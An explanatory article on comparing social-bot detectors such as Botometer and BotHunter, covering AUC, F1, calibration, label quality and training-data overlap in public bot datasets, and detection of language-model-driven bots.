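# Comparing social-bot detectors by AUC and F1: why the two measures can rank the same tools differently

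## Bot scores, thresholds, AUC and F1

A social bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software. Some social bots do useful work, such as passing on disaster warnings or links to new research papers. Others pass for people. In the 2014 election for mayor of Rome, one of the runners-up used almost 1,000 automated accounts with detailed profiles and thousands of genuine followers. They posted only a few tweets a day, mostly quotations, but they all retweeted each of the candidate's tweets within minutes. *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2016) reports that these accounts were extremely hard to distinguish from genuine ones.

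Researchers disagree about how much automation makes a bot. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024), in *Social Bots*, require only partial control by algorithms. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, reserve the word for fully automated accounts. *Exploring social bots* (2024) falls between the two, requiring an account to be "automated enough" to produce content or interact with others. A politician's account on which staff schedule some of the posts is a bot under the first definition but not the second, so whether a tool is right to flag it depends on the definition used.

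Some researchers look for bots in order to study them, for example to see who amplified a rumour about a vaccine. Others want to remove bots from their data, because a count of posts is a poor measure of public opinion if software produced many of them. Both groups have too many accounts to check by hand, so they use a detector, a tool that takes data about an account and returns either a label (bot or human) or a bot score, a number that is higher the more bot-like the account looks. Well-known findings depend on such tools, including an estimate, cited by Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, that social bots posted 19% of the tweets about the 2016 US presidential election. Researchers compare detectors because a poor one makes estimates like this unreliable.

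### The detectors

The most widely used detector is Botometer, which Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media launched in 2014 for Twitter (now X). It computes more than 1,000 features of an account, such as posting rhythm, vocabulary and follower counts, and feeds them to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each classify the account as bot or human. The raw bot score is the share of trees that classify it as a bot, so 70 trees out of 100 give 0.7. Version 3 treats all bots as one class. Version 4 has a separate forest for each of several kinds of bot, such as spammers and fake followers, and uses the score from the forest with the clearest result. Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020) presented this version in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*. Botometer no longer scores accounts live. According to Elmas (2026), in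 *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Botometer checks fell to zero in July 2023 after Twitter tightened access to its data, and the tool returned in September 2024 as Botometer X, which provides only past scores.

BotometerLite, a faster detector from the same group, uses only 20 features, all from the account's profile (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019, *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*).

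BotHunter, from Carnegie Mellon University, is a set of models for different amounts of data. As Beskow and Carley (2018) explain in *Its All in a Name*, Tier 0 needs only a user name or the text of one tweet, Tier 1 adds the profile, Tier 2 adds the account's timeline, and Tier 3 adds its friends' timelines.

Digital-DNA methods encode a timeline as a string of letters, with A for a tweet, T for a reply and C for a retweet. Genuine users' behavior varies too much for them to share long stretches of these strings, so a long stretch that recurs across hundreds of accounts suggests automation. The original method of Cresci and colleagues labels each account in a group as suspicious or not. *A comparative study of Bot Detection techniques methods* (2021) describes later variants that compress each string and feed the compression statistics to a trained classifier.

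### Ten accounts and one threshold

Researchers test a detector on accounts already labelled as bot or human, often by someone inspecting each one. In an invented example, a detector gives four bots scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, and six humans scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.25, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. It has done fairly well, but it scored one bot far too low and one human too high.

To turn scores into labels, the researcher picks a threshold and calls an account a bot if its score is at or above it. The tool does not necessarily supply one. Elmas notes that Botometer has no official threshold, and *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) criticizes many researchers for simply using the midpoint of the scale. The choice can matter a good deal. Beskow and Carley (2020), in *Social Cybersecurity Chapter 13*, found that in a collection of tweets about COVID-19, the share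 of accounts classed as bots on a given day could vary from about 25% to 48%, depending on the tool and the threshold.

At a threshold of 0.5, the ten accounts fall into four cells:

| | Called a bot (0.5 or higher) | Called human (below 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual bots (4)** | 3 true positives (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) | 1 false negative (0.2) |
| **Actual humans (6)** | 1 false positive (0.6) | 5 true negatives (0.3, 0.25, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |

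All the measures for a single threshold come from these four counts.

- The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of actual bots that the detector calls bots: 3/4 = 0.75. Formulas write it as T.
- The false positive rate is the share of actual humans that the detector calls bots: 1/6, or about 0.17. Formulas write it as F. Some papers report specificity instead, which is 1 minus F, here 0.83.
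- Precision is the share of accounts called bots that really are bots. The detector flagged four accounts and three of them are bots, so precision is 3/4 = 0.75.

The false positive rate is the share of humans that the detector wrongly flags, and the shortfall in precision is the share of flagged accounts that are human. They are easy to confuse because both count the same wrongly flagged humans. With six humans and four flagged accounts, one wrongly flagged human gives a false positive rate of 17% and a shortfall in precision of 25%.

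F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With precision and recall both at 0.75, F1 is also 0.75. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two values, so it is high only when both are high. At a threshold of 0.9, the detector would have correctly flagged one account and no others, giving a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. The ordinary average of those is 0.63, but F1 is 0.40. Beskow and Carley (2020) say they use F1 because most tasks need a reasonable amount of both precision and recall.

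In terms of the four cells, F1 is twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the false negatives, which here is 6/8, or 0.75. The formula does not include the five humans the detector correctly classified. F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. This is normally bots, but if it were humans, the same ten calls would give 0.83.

Two detectors can have the same F1 but make different mixtures of errors. Cresci and colleagues tested their digital-DNA method on 464 bots that advertised Amazon products, mixed with about as many genuine accounts. It flagged no genuine accounts but missed 66 bots. An earlier method by Ahmed and colleagues missed only 30 bots but wrongly flagged 41 genuine accounts. Both methods had an F1 of 0.923. Someone who meant to suspend the flagged accounts would surely prefer the first method, but someone who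 wanted to leave as few bots as possible in a dataset might well prefer the second.

### Prevalence and calibration

Four of the ten accounts in the example are bots, so the prevalence (the share of accounts that are bots, written π) is 0.4. It was probably much lower on Twitter itself. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Online Human-Bot Interactions* that between 9% and 15% of active accounts were bots. That estimate is now old and covers the whole platform, so a particular conversation may have had a much higher or lower share.

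Precision depends on prevalence, because a detector has more chances to flag a human by mistake when there are more humans around:

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

With π = 0.4, T = 0.75 and F = 1/6, the formula gives a precision of 0.75, which matches the table. At a prevalence of 15%, with T and F unchanged, precision falls to 0.44, so more than half of the flagged accounts would be human.

Prevalence also affects what a bot score means. The raw score only records how many trees classified the account as a bot, so a score of 0.7 does not necessarily mean a 70% chance that the account is a bot. Yang and colleagues (2024) report that Botometer's users very commonly read it that way. Scores are well calibrated when they match the actual frequency of bots, so that about 30% of accounts with a score of 0.3, for example, are bots.

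Botometer's developers tried to bring the two together in version 3. They fitted a logistic curve that converts the forest's raw outputs into estimated probabilities, a technique called Platt scaling. The curve moves the scores up or down but keeps them in the same order. (The deployed version 4 skips this step. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues judged that its scores already corresponded well to the labels.)

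Even after this correction, the probability reflects the mixture of bots and humans in the training data, where bots are usually much more common than on the platform. Version 3 therefore offers a second figure, the complete automation probability, which uses Bayes' rule to take prevalence into account:

P(bot | score) = π × P(score | bot) / [π × P(score | bot) + (1 − π) × P(score | human)]

Here P(score | bot) describes how common the score is among bots, and P(score | human) how common it is among humans. Botometer's developers estimated both from their training data and set π at 0.15, the top of the 2017 range. If a score is four times as common among bots as among humans, an account with that score has an 80% chance of being a bot in a collection that is half bots, but a 41% chance in one that is 15% bots.

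### Every threshold at once

The F1 of 0.75 is for a threshold of 0.5, and the detector could do better or worse at 0.3 or 0.7. One way to judge the scores without choosing a threshold is to pair every bot with every human and count how often the bot has the higher score.

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bot outscores a randomly chosen human. Four bots and six humans make 24 pairs. The bots with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 outscore all six humans, which gives 18 pairs in the right order. The bot with 0.2 outscores only the three humans with 0.1, which adds 3, so the AUC is 21/24 = 0.875. A tie counts as half a pair. If the last bot had scored 0.25, level with one of the humans, the total would have been 21.5 pairs and the AUC about 0.90.

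An AUC of 1 means every bot outscores every human. Random scores would produce an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a lower AUC means the detector tends to score humans above bots. Yang and colleagues (2019) found some AUCs below 0.5 when they trained a classifier on one collection of labelled accounts and tested it on another. The early versions of Botometer had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.94, and Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues reported 0.99 for version 4 when they tested it on accounts from the same collections that supplied its training data.

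AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. For the ten accounts, lowering the threshold from one score to the next gives the following points. The calls at 0.5 are the same as at 0.6 because no account scores between the two.

| Threshold | Bots flagged (of 4) | Humans flagged (of 6) | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
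|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the detector flags nobody. As the threshold falls, the curve rises straight up to 0.75 as the first three bots cross it, then runs right as three humans follow. At a false positive rate of 0.5, it rises to 1 as the last bot crosses the threshold, then continues along the top to the right edge. The area under the curve consists of two rectangles, one 0.5 wide and 0.75 high, the other 0.5 wide and 1 high. Their total area is 0.375 + 0.5 = 0.875, the same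 as the pair count.

The two results agree because the area under the curve is another way of counting the pairs. Each human accounts for one-sixth of the curve's width, and the curve's height over that sixth is the share of bots that score above that human. This share is three-quarters for the humans with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.25, and 100% for the three with 0.1. The area is the average of these shares.

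AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Platt scaling therefore cannot change AUC, but it can change F1 by moving scores across a fixed threshold. In the table, one detector's F1 on the same accounts ranges from 0.40 to 0.86, while its AUC stays at 0.875.

Papers on bot detection often report both AUC and F1, and the two measures do not always favour the same tool. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues compared Botometer version 4 with tweetbotornot2, an independent detector packaged for the programming language R. On gilani-17, a set of accounts that four undergraduates labelled by hand, tweetbotornot2 had the higher AUC, but its F1 was no better than Botometer's. AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, while F1 measures performance at a single threshold, which may have been a poor choice for one of the tools.

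## Choosing labelled accounts from public repositories

AUC and F1 are both calculated as if the labels were correct. On gilani-17, tweetbotornot2's higher AUC shows that its scores agreed better with the labels given by the four undergraduates, who had judged each account from a table of key facts. If the students often mistook busy people for bots, tweetbotornot2 may have a higher AUC only because it makes the same mistake.

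Researchers often take their labelled accounts from the Bot Repository, which Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media runs as a central place to share annotated Twitter datasets. The terms on its *Datasets* page allow academic use only. The collection held 18 datasets when Feng, Tan and colleagues wrote *TwiBot-22* (2022). Different research groups made these datasets for different purposes and found their bots in very different ways.

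### How the accounts got their labels

Yang and colleagues (2019) counted the accounts in 14 of the repository's datasets. The bot shares below are recomputations from their counts.

| Dataset | Bots | Humans | Bot share | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| caverlee | 15,483 | 14,833 | 51% | Honeypots (bots) |
| cresci-17 | 7,049 | 2,764 | 72% | Spam campaigns and bought followers (bots); replies to a question (humans) |
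| varol-icwsm | 733 | 1,495 | 33% | Manual annotation |
| gilani-17 | 1,090 | 1,413 | 44% | Manual annotation |
| cresci-rtbust | 353 | 340 | 51% | Manual annotation |
| botometer-feedback | 139 | 380 | 27% | Manual annotation |
| cresci-stock | 7,102 | 6,174 | 53% | Similar timelines |
| midterm-18 | 42,446 | 8,092 | 84% | Timing patterns (bots); manual annotation (humans) |
| pronbots | 17,882 | 0 | 100% | Links to scam sites |
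| vendor-purchased | 1,087 | 0 | 100% | Bought followers |
| botwiki | 698 | 0 | 100% | Self-declared bots |
| political-bots | 62 | 0 | 100% | A Twitter user's list |
| celebrity | 0 | 5,918 | 0% | Well-known people |
| verified | 0 | 1,987 | 0% | Twitter's verified badge |

The botwiki labels are probably the most reliable because they come from an online archive of accounts that openly declare themselves bots, such as accounts that post computer-generated art. The vendor-purchased labels are also fairly reliable, since researchers bought the followers from several companies. But a detector that recognizes an art bot or a purchased follower may still miss a bot whose owner has tried to disguise it.

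A honeypot is a fake, mostly inactive account that a researcher controls. Real people have little reason to contact it, so the researcher assumes that any account that does is malicious. The honeypots behind the caverlee dataset ran from December 2009 to August 2010. They attracted bots that approach strangers and would have missed a bot that only retweets one politician.

Manual annotation can cover any kind of account. The gilani-17 accounts came from four bands of follower numbers, the varol-icwsm accounts from each tenth of Botometer's score range, and the cresci-rtbust accounts from people and bots that retweeted Italian tweets in the second half of June 2018. The weakness of manual annotation is that it depends on the annotators' judgement. Annotators agreed on only 75% of the varol-icwsm accounts, and *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 test in which crowdworkers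 identified social spambots, which imitate ordinary users, with less than 24% accuracy.

Timing can reveal bots that look normal individually. The bots in midterm-18 were identified through suspicious correlations in when accounts were created and when they tweeted during the 2018 US midterm elections. Twitter later suspended most of these accounts, which supports the labels. The bots in cresci-stock had similar timelines in tweets about particular shares. A detector that examines one account at a time cannot detect such coordination, so Yang and colleagues left cresci-stock out of their training and test data.

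The human labels need as much scrutiny as the bot labels. Celebrity and verified accounts count as human because a known person or organization stands behind them, but they may still use scheduling software to post. Datasets also differ in what they count as a bot. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *TwiBot-20*, set out to find bots with malicious goals, whereas the bots in botwiki are mostly harmless. A detector that ignores harmless automation could therefore do well on TwiBot-20 and badly on botwiki.

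### Pairing bots with humans from another source

Six of the 14 datasets contain only bots or only humans, so an evaluator has to combine them with accounts from other datasets. Yang and colleagues split the verified accounts into two parts and paired one with botwiki and the other with vendor-purchased, to get roughly equal numbers of bots and humans. Bots would have made up 26% of the mixture if they had paired botwiki with all 1,987 verified accounts, and 11% if they had paired it with the celebrity accounts. For reasons explained in a later section, this choice changes F1 even if the detector's error rates stay the same, but it does not change AUC in the same way.

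AUC does not protect against the other danger, that the detector learns to recognize the source of an account. Verified accounts all have a badge and botwiki accounts mostly do not, so Yang and colleagues removed the most obvious clue by setting the badge feature to "false" for the verified humans. But verified people also tend to have many followers, and a detector could separate the two groups by follower count alone. It would then give high bot scores to ordinary people with 80 followers, and the test would not reveal this because it contains no such people.

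Even a dataset with both classes can have this problem. The humans in cresci-17 came from earlier work on detecting natural disasters through Twitter. They had tweeted the word "earthquake", and an automated account had replied to ask for details. Their answers confirmed that they were human, but their timelines also contained a word that the bots rarely used.

### Near-perfect scores from one question

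Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, noticed the earthquake clue when they tested how well very simple rules performed. For each of the common benchmark datasets, they looked up the best published result, then trained decision trees with at most four levels of yes/no questions, using only the kinds of feature that the best detector had used.

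| Dataset | Levels of questions | Accuracy | F1 | Shortfall from best published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-17 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| midterm-18 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| caverlee | 2 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| gilani-17 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| cresci-rtbust | 4 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.22 |

The trees came within five percentage points of the published accuracy on seven of the ten datasets that had one. They fell far short on cresci-rtbust, probably because the best detector used the time between retweets, which Hays and colleagues did not have. In caverlee, the date an account joined Twitter was an important clue, perhaps because spam accounts rarely survived long, so the ones the honeypots caught were seldom old.

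These trees would also score well on AUC. A tree with one question gives only two different scores, so its ROC curve has a single corner, and the area under it is the average of the true positive rate and the specificity. Hays and colleagues report this average as balanced accuracy. As AUCs, their figures are 0.97 on cresci-17, 0.95 on midterm-18 and 0.80 on TwiBot-20. An AUC of 0.95 on midterm-18 is therefore weak evidence that a detector trained on that dataset has learned anything general about bots.

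Hays and colleagues trained random forests on each dataset and tested them on the others, using four features that nearly all the datasets share: the numbers of followers, accounts followed, tweets and list memberships. Most did no better than guessing. If bots were simply easy to spot, a rule from one dataset should have worked on the next. The researchers then trained on all the datasets except one and tested on the remaining one. For six of the ten datasets, balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.77 or higher for midterm-18, cresci-15 and cresci-17, but these share accounts or collection methods with other datasets in the group.

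Hays and colleagues also trained a decision tree to identify which of seven datasets a spam bot came from. Its balanced accuracy was 0.75, compared with about 0.14 for guessing. So spam bots from different collections do not look much like samples from one population.

Four counts describe an account only roughly, and a detector with more information might transfer better, though Hays and colleagues got similar results when they used every feature that a given pair of datasets had in common. Yang and colleagues had some success by choosing their training data carefully. A model trained on five selected datasets had an AUC of 0.99 on midterm-18, which it had not seen, whereas the same kind of model trained on eight datasets had an AUC of only 0.83. On cresci-rtbust, though, the model trained on the five selected datasets had an AUC of only 0.60. They also found no clear relation between how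 easily other models detect the bots in a dataset and how well a model trained on that dataset detects bots elsewhere.

### Leaving one botnet out

A botnet is a group of bots under common control, and its members often share habits that other bots lack. If some members are in the training data and others in the test data, a detector can succeed by memorizing those habits. Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *LOBO* with a test they called "leave one botnet out".

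Researchers took 500 accounts from each of 14 kinds of bot and added an equal number of genuine users. They trained one classifier on all the kinds and another on all but one, and repeated the procedure 100 times for each kind. Average accuracy was 94% when the training data included the kind being tested. When they left that kind out, the classifier recognized 58% of its bots on average. It recognized 98% of the Bursty Bots, which lured users to blacklisted websites, but fewer than 1% of one group of social spambots.

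The withheld accounts were all bots, so the 58% is a recall at one threshold. It does not include false positives, and there is no accompanying AUC. Some of the missed bots may have scored just below the threshold, in which case a lower threshold would have caught them. An evaluator repeating the test should add human accounts from a source the detector has not seen and report both AUC and F1.

For most kinds of bot, the classifier needed only a few examples to start recognizing the rest. This makes it easier to update a detector after finding a new botnet, but it also means that a small overlap between training and test data can give one tool a large advantage in a comparison.

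### When a tool has already seen the test

The Botometer that Yang and colleagues used as their baseline had trained on eight of the datasets in the first table: caverlee, varol-icwsm, cresci-17, pronbots, celebrity, vendor-purchased, botometer-feedback and political-bots. Its AUC was 0.97 in cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the training data for testing, but only 0.67 on gilani-17, which was not in its training data. Comparing this Botometer on caverlee with a new detector that has not trained on that dataset is therefore not a like-for-like test.

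The overlap between a dataset and a detector's training data depends on the detector's version. The 2019 Botometer was not trained on cresci-rtbust or cresci-stock, but Hays and colleagues list both among the datasets used for version 4's groups of bots. *Profils d'utilisateurs Twitter*, a data.gouv.fr dataset that holds the training data for a public French bot detector, merges at least eight of the repository's datasets, including gilani-17, botwiki and midterm-18.

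Evaluators can't rely on dataset names to detect overlap because some collections include accounts from others. The same fake followers appear in cresci-15 and cresci-17, and the pan-2019 collection includes accounts from both, as well as from varol and caverlee. Evaluators have to match account IDs, and should then check for different accounts from the same botnet.

A tool can also influence which accounts enter a dataset. The botometer-feedback dataset consists of accounts that Botometer's users had reported as wrongly scored. Testing the version that produced those scores on these accounts is biased against it, because the accounts were selected for its reported errors. Later versions trained on the same accounts, so the test may be biased in their favour.

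### What wrong labels do to AUC and F1

Suppose a test has 500 bots and 500 humans, and 100 of the bots are well disguised. Detector A scores all 500 bots above every human. Detector B scores only the 400 obvious bots that high, and scores the disguised ones like humans. At their thresholds, A flags all the bots and B flags the 400 obvious ones. Now suppose 100 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, either at random (50 in each class) or because the annotators labelled every disguised bot as human.

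| Labels | A: AUC | A: F1 | B: AUC | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 100 wrong at random | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 100 disguised bots labelled human | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Random errors make both detectors look worse but leave A ahead. Of the 500 accounts that A flags, 450 still have a bot label, so its precision and recall both fall to 0.90. For AUC there is a simple rule when the classes are equal in size and a share e of each class has the wrong label:

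measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (true AUC − 0.5)

With e = 0.1, every detector's AUC moves a fifth of the way toward 0.5, so the order by AUC stays the same apart from chance differences in which labels are wrong. The order by F1 is less dependable because some humans are now mislabelled as bots, and a detector that flags more accounts has more of these counted as correct detections. For example, a third detector flags 600 accounts, 485 of them bots. Its F1 is 0.88 on correct labels, just below B's 0.89, but 0.81 with the random errors, just above B's 0.80.

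The last row is more worrying. B misses the same bots as the annotators and gets a perfect score, while A is penalised for finding them. Both measures rank the worse detector first, and neither score shows the error. This is plausible in practice, since people tend to miss disguised bots. Hays and colleagues also cite evidence that annotators are quicker to suspect accounts whose opinions they oppose.

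Published figures on label quality seldom distinguish random from systematic errors. *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024) describes the MISBOT dataset, for which 315 people each annotated 1,000 accounts, plus 20 with known answers as a check. The 300 people who passed the check averaged about 94% on the known accounts, but accounts with known answers are likely to be the easy ones. The annotators' agreement with each other was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

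### TwiBot-20, TwiBot-22 and MGTAB

Newer datasets are larger and include the links between accounts. Detectors based on graph neural networks need these links because they classify an account partly by its connections. Dataset creators have also tried to improve the labels, with mixed results.

TwiBot-20 started from 40 well-known accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sport, and from less famous people active in the same discussions, then followed their connections outwards. It has about 229,600 accounts, but only 11,826 are labelled (6,589 bots and 5,237 humans). Five crowdworkers judged each account, and four had to agree. The researchers direct-messaged questions to many of the disputed accounts, examined the rest themselves, and discarded those they could not agree on, which probably left out some of the hardest cases. They also labelled every verified account human, so the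 decision tree of Hays and colleagues reaches an F1 of 0.86 by checking only whether an account is verified.

TwiBot-22 has a million labelled accounts, 139,943 of them bots. The crawl began from the account of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Seventeen researchers from the group that built the dataset labelled 1,000 accounts, with five judging each. Eight hand-written rules and seven trained classifiers then produced rough labels for the rest, and another model combined these into final labels, a method known as weak supervision. The final labels were 90.5% accurate on the 200 expert-labelled accounts kept for testing.

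That figure comes from only 200 accounts, so its margin of error is about four points either way. If 14% of those accounts were bots, as in the full dataset, a rule that labelled every account human would be 86% accurate. An error rate of 9.5% over a million accounts also comes to about 95,000 wrong labels, which is a lot for a dataset with 140,000 bots. Testing detectors on these labels is also somewhat circular, because the labelling classifiers included graph neural networks. When Feng and colleagues tested 35 detectors on the dataset, graph-based detectors took the top five places. Graph methods may be better, but they may also share some of the labellers' mistakes.

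Some papers wrongly compare the label accuracy of TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22. TwiBot-20 used a crowdworker's annotations only if the worker answered more than 80% of test questions correctly. The TwiBot-22 paper compares its own label accuracy of 90.5% with this "80% accuracy standard", and *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) states that the newer labels are 10.5% more accurate. But the 80% was a minimum score for workers, and nobody had measured the accuracy of the final TwiBot-20 labels, which also went through several further checks. Better evidence comes from a separate study by the TwiBot-22 team, in which six researchers judged 500 accounts from each dataset and agreed more often with the TwiBot-22 labels.

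Shi, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *MGTAB*, criticized TwiBot-22 for extending 1,000 manual labels to a million accounts, and labelled their own accounts manually. Nine experts judged each of 10,199 accounts, and the majority vote classed 2,748 as bots and 7,451 as humans. Three other experts rechecked a tenth of the labels and put their accuracy at 97.8%. This is good evidence that the labels are consistent, though experts from one team may well make the same mistakes. The accounts also come from a narrow setting, an online debate about Japan's release of nuclear wastewater into the sea. The researchers removed accounts that had no followers or followed nobody, which would exclude a botnet like the Bursty Bots, whose members had no followers and followed nobody.

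Qiao and colleagues ran 11 detectors on TwiBot-22 and got F1 scores between 0.30 and 0.58, whereas most of them scored above 0.95 on cresci-15. They attribute the difference to TwiBot-22's weak labels, while Feng and colleagues suggest that bots have become better at hiding. F1 may also be low partly because only 14% of TwiBot-22's accounts are bots. AUC could have helped test this explanation, since it does not depend on the share of bots, but Qiao and colleagues report only accuracy and F1.

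### Bots driven by language models

Most of the repository's bots predate ChatGPT, and manual annotation is likely to be even less reliable for bots that write fluently. One alternative is to look for slips by the bots. Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found 1,140 accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT and checked them by hand. Qiao and colleagues explain that these bots had given themselves away in their tweets, so more careful ones would have been missed. The resulting dataset, Fox8-23, also has the pairing problem. According to *TRACE-Bot* (2026), its humans come from botometer-feedback, gilani-17, midterm-18 and varol-icwsm. If the humans' tweets are as old as those datasets, a detector could separate the classes by topic or date.

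Qiao and colleagues created their own bots instead of searching for existing ones. Their dataset, BotSim-24, combines 1,907 real Reddit users with 1,000 simulated bots, which used the language model GPT-4o-mini to write posts and choose whom to answer. The bots' task was to spread disinformation in six news forums while appearing to be ordinary members. The human labels are less certain than the bot labels because they depend on how the researchers filtered real accounts.

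The 11 detectors had F1 scores between 0.31 and 0.87 on BotSim-24. A detector that combined text with profile data scored lowest, and BotRGCN, a graph neural network, scored highest. The researchers had collected the human posts beforehand, so no human could reply to a bot. Every link between a bot and a human therefore ran from bot to human, and the graph detectors could use that pattern. For this reason, the scores may not mean that language models can imitate how people write but not how they connect with others. When Qiao and colleagues reversed some of the links at random, performance fell at first, then recovered as the reversed links formed a new pattern.

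Newer work has added more simulations. *BotVerse* (2026) builds one on real data from the social network Bluesky and describes it as a safe place to study such bots without releasing them. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) tests detectors trained on TwiBot-22 on four simulated datasets. One contained only bots, so the researchers added 1,000 humans. Older datasets are still used for training. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta et al. (2026) trained their detectors on TwiBot-20, cresci-17 and caverlee. A simulation can supply new kinds of bot whose labels are known for certain, but a detector that does well on it may have learned patterns specific to the simulator.

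### Why researchers still use the repositories

Platforms keep their detection systems and data secret. Without shared data, each research group would test its own detector on its own accounts, and nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better tool or an easier test. Feng and colleagues could rerun 35 detectors on nine datasets with the same training and test split only because the data were available, and they published their code.

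Outsiders can also find faults in shared data. Hays and colleagues discovered the earthquake clue by examining the accounts in a public dataset. A private test set might have a similar flaw that no outsider could find. The repositories are a reasonable place to start a comparison, as long as the evaluator reports each dataset separately, because midterm-18 alone would supply 45% of the bots in a pool of all 14 datasets in the first table.

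### Checks before using a dataset as ground truth

1. Trace the labels to the people or rules that produced them, for bots and humans separately. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) uses 2,432 accounts that circulate on the code-sharing site GitHub, with labels from a manual review for an earlier project. Before relying on such a collection, an evaluator should find out who did the review and what they counted as a bot.

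2. Compare the number of accounts with the original paper. The repository's copies of gilani-17 and caverlee are smaller than the originals, which have at least 35% more accounts. Some datasets are only lists of account numbers, and deleted accounts and missing timelines cause further losses, which the next section takes up.

3. Train a decision tree with one or two questions on the dataset. If it comes close to the detectors' scores, look at what it asks. A question about the verified badge or the word "earthquake" points to the way someone collected the data. Removing that one feature may not be enough, so train the tree again afterwards.

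4. For a combined dataset, record where each account came from and try to predict the source among the humans alone. If this is easy, a detector can probably do it too. Add ordinary humans from the same time, language and topic as the bots.

5. List the training data of every tool, by version, and remove matching accounts. Where the botnets are known, keep each one entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. If a tool's developers do not disclose its training data, report the overlap as unknown.

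6. Relabel a random sample of at least 200 accounts, with two or more people who cannot see the existing labels or any bot scores. Then do the same for accounts on which the detectors disagree most, because wrong labels there have the most influence on which tool comes out ahead. If the errors are concentrated in one kind of account, correct them or report that group separately before computing either measure.

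## Giving each detector comparable information about an account

Even with sound labels, a comparison is unfair if one detector gets more information about each account than another. BotometerLite uses only the profile, while Botometer version 4 also uses the account's 200 most recent tweets and other people's tweets that mention it. If Botometer version 4 scores higher, the reason may be a better method or just the additional data.

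### Profiles, posts and networks

Profile data are the easiest to collect. They consist of the user's name, description and creation date, a few settings, and counts of tweets, followers and accounts followed. BotometerLite and BotHunter's Tier 1 use these data. Researchers request them through the platform's API (application programming interface), and Twitter's old free API let them look up 8.6 million profiles a day with one key. Each tweet also included a copy of its author's profile. As Yang and colleagues (2019) point out, researchers who had already collected tweets could therefore score the accounts without further requests, using each profile as it was when the account tweeted.

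Recent posts also show what an account writes and when. Botometer and BotHunter's Tier 2 use them, and some digital-DNA methods need the full timeline. Botometer also computes features of an account's network, but it does so from the tweets and mentions it has already fetched. The free API allowed users to collect these for 43,200 accounts a day, so *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) warns that a study of millions of accounts could take weeks or months.

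Network data show who follows whom. Graph detectors such as BotRGCN use these links, and BotHunter's Tier 3 also uses the timelines of an account's friends (Twitter's term for the accounts a user follows). Yang and colleagues (2024) consider this information very useful for detecting bots but very slow to fetch.

Twitter, now X, ended free access in 2023. In April 2026 it replaced its $200 entry-level plan with payment per item (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). Two software vendors, Blotato and OpenTweet, in *X API Pay-Per-Use*, list the price as $0.005 per post and $0.010 per user profile. Blotato also lists $0.010 per follower or friend. A third vendor, Xpoz (2026), checked X's documentation on October 4 and found these prices unchanged.

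The costs below are calculated from those prices. They assume 200 posts per timeline, 500 friends and 500 followers.

| Data for one account | Detectors that use such data | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | BotometerLite, BotHunter Tier 1 | $0.01 |
| Profile and posts | Botometer version 4 (plus $0.005 per mention), BotHunter Tier 2 | $1.01 |
| Profile, posts, and lists of friends and followers | Graph detectors | $11.01 |
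| Profile, posts, list of friends, and the friends' posts | BotHunter Tier 3 | $506.01 |

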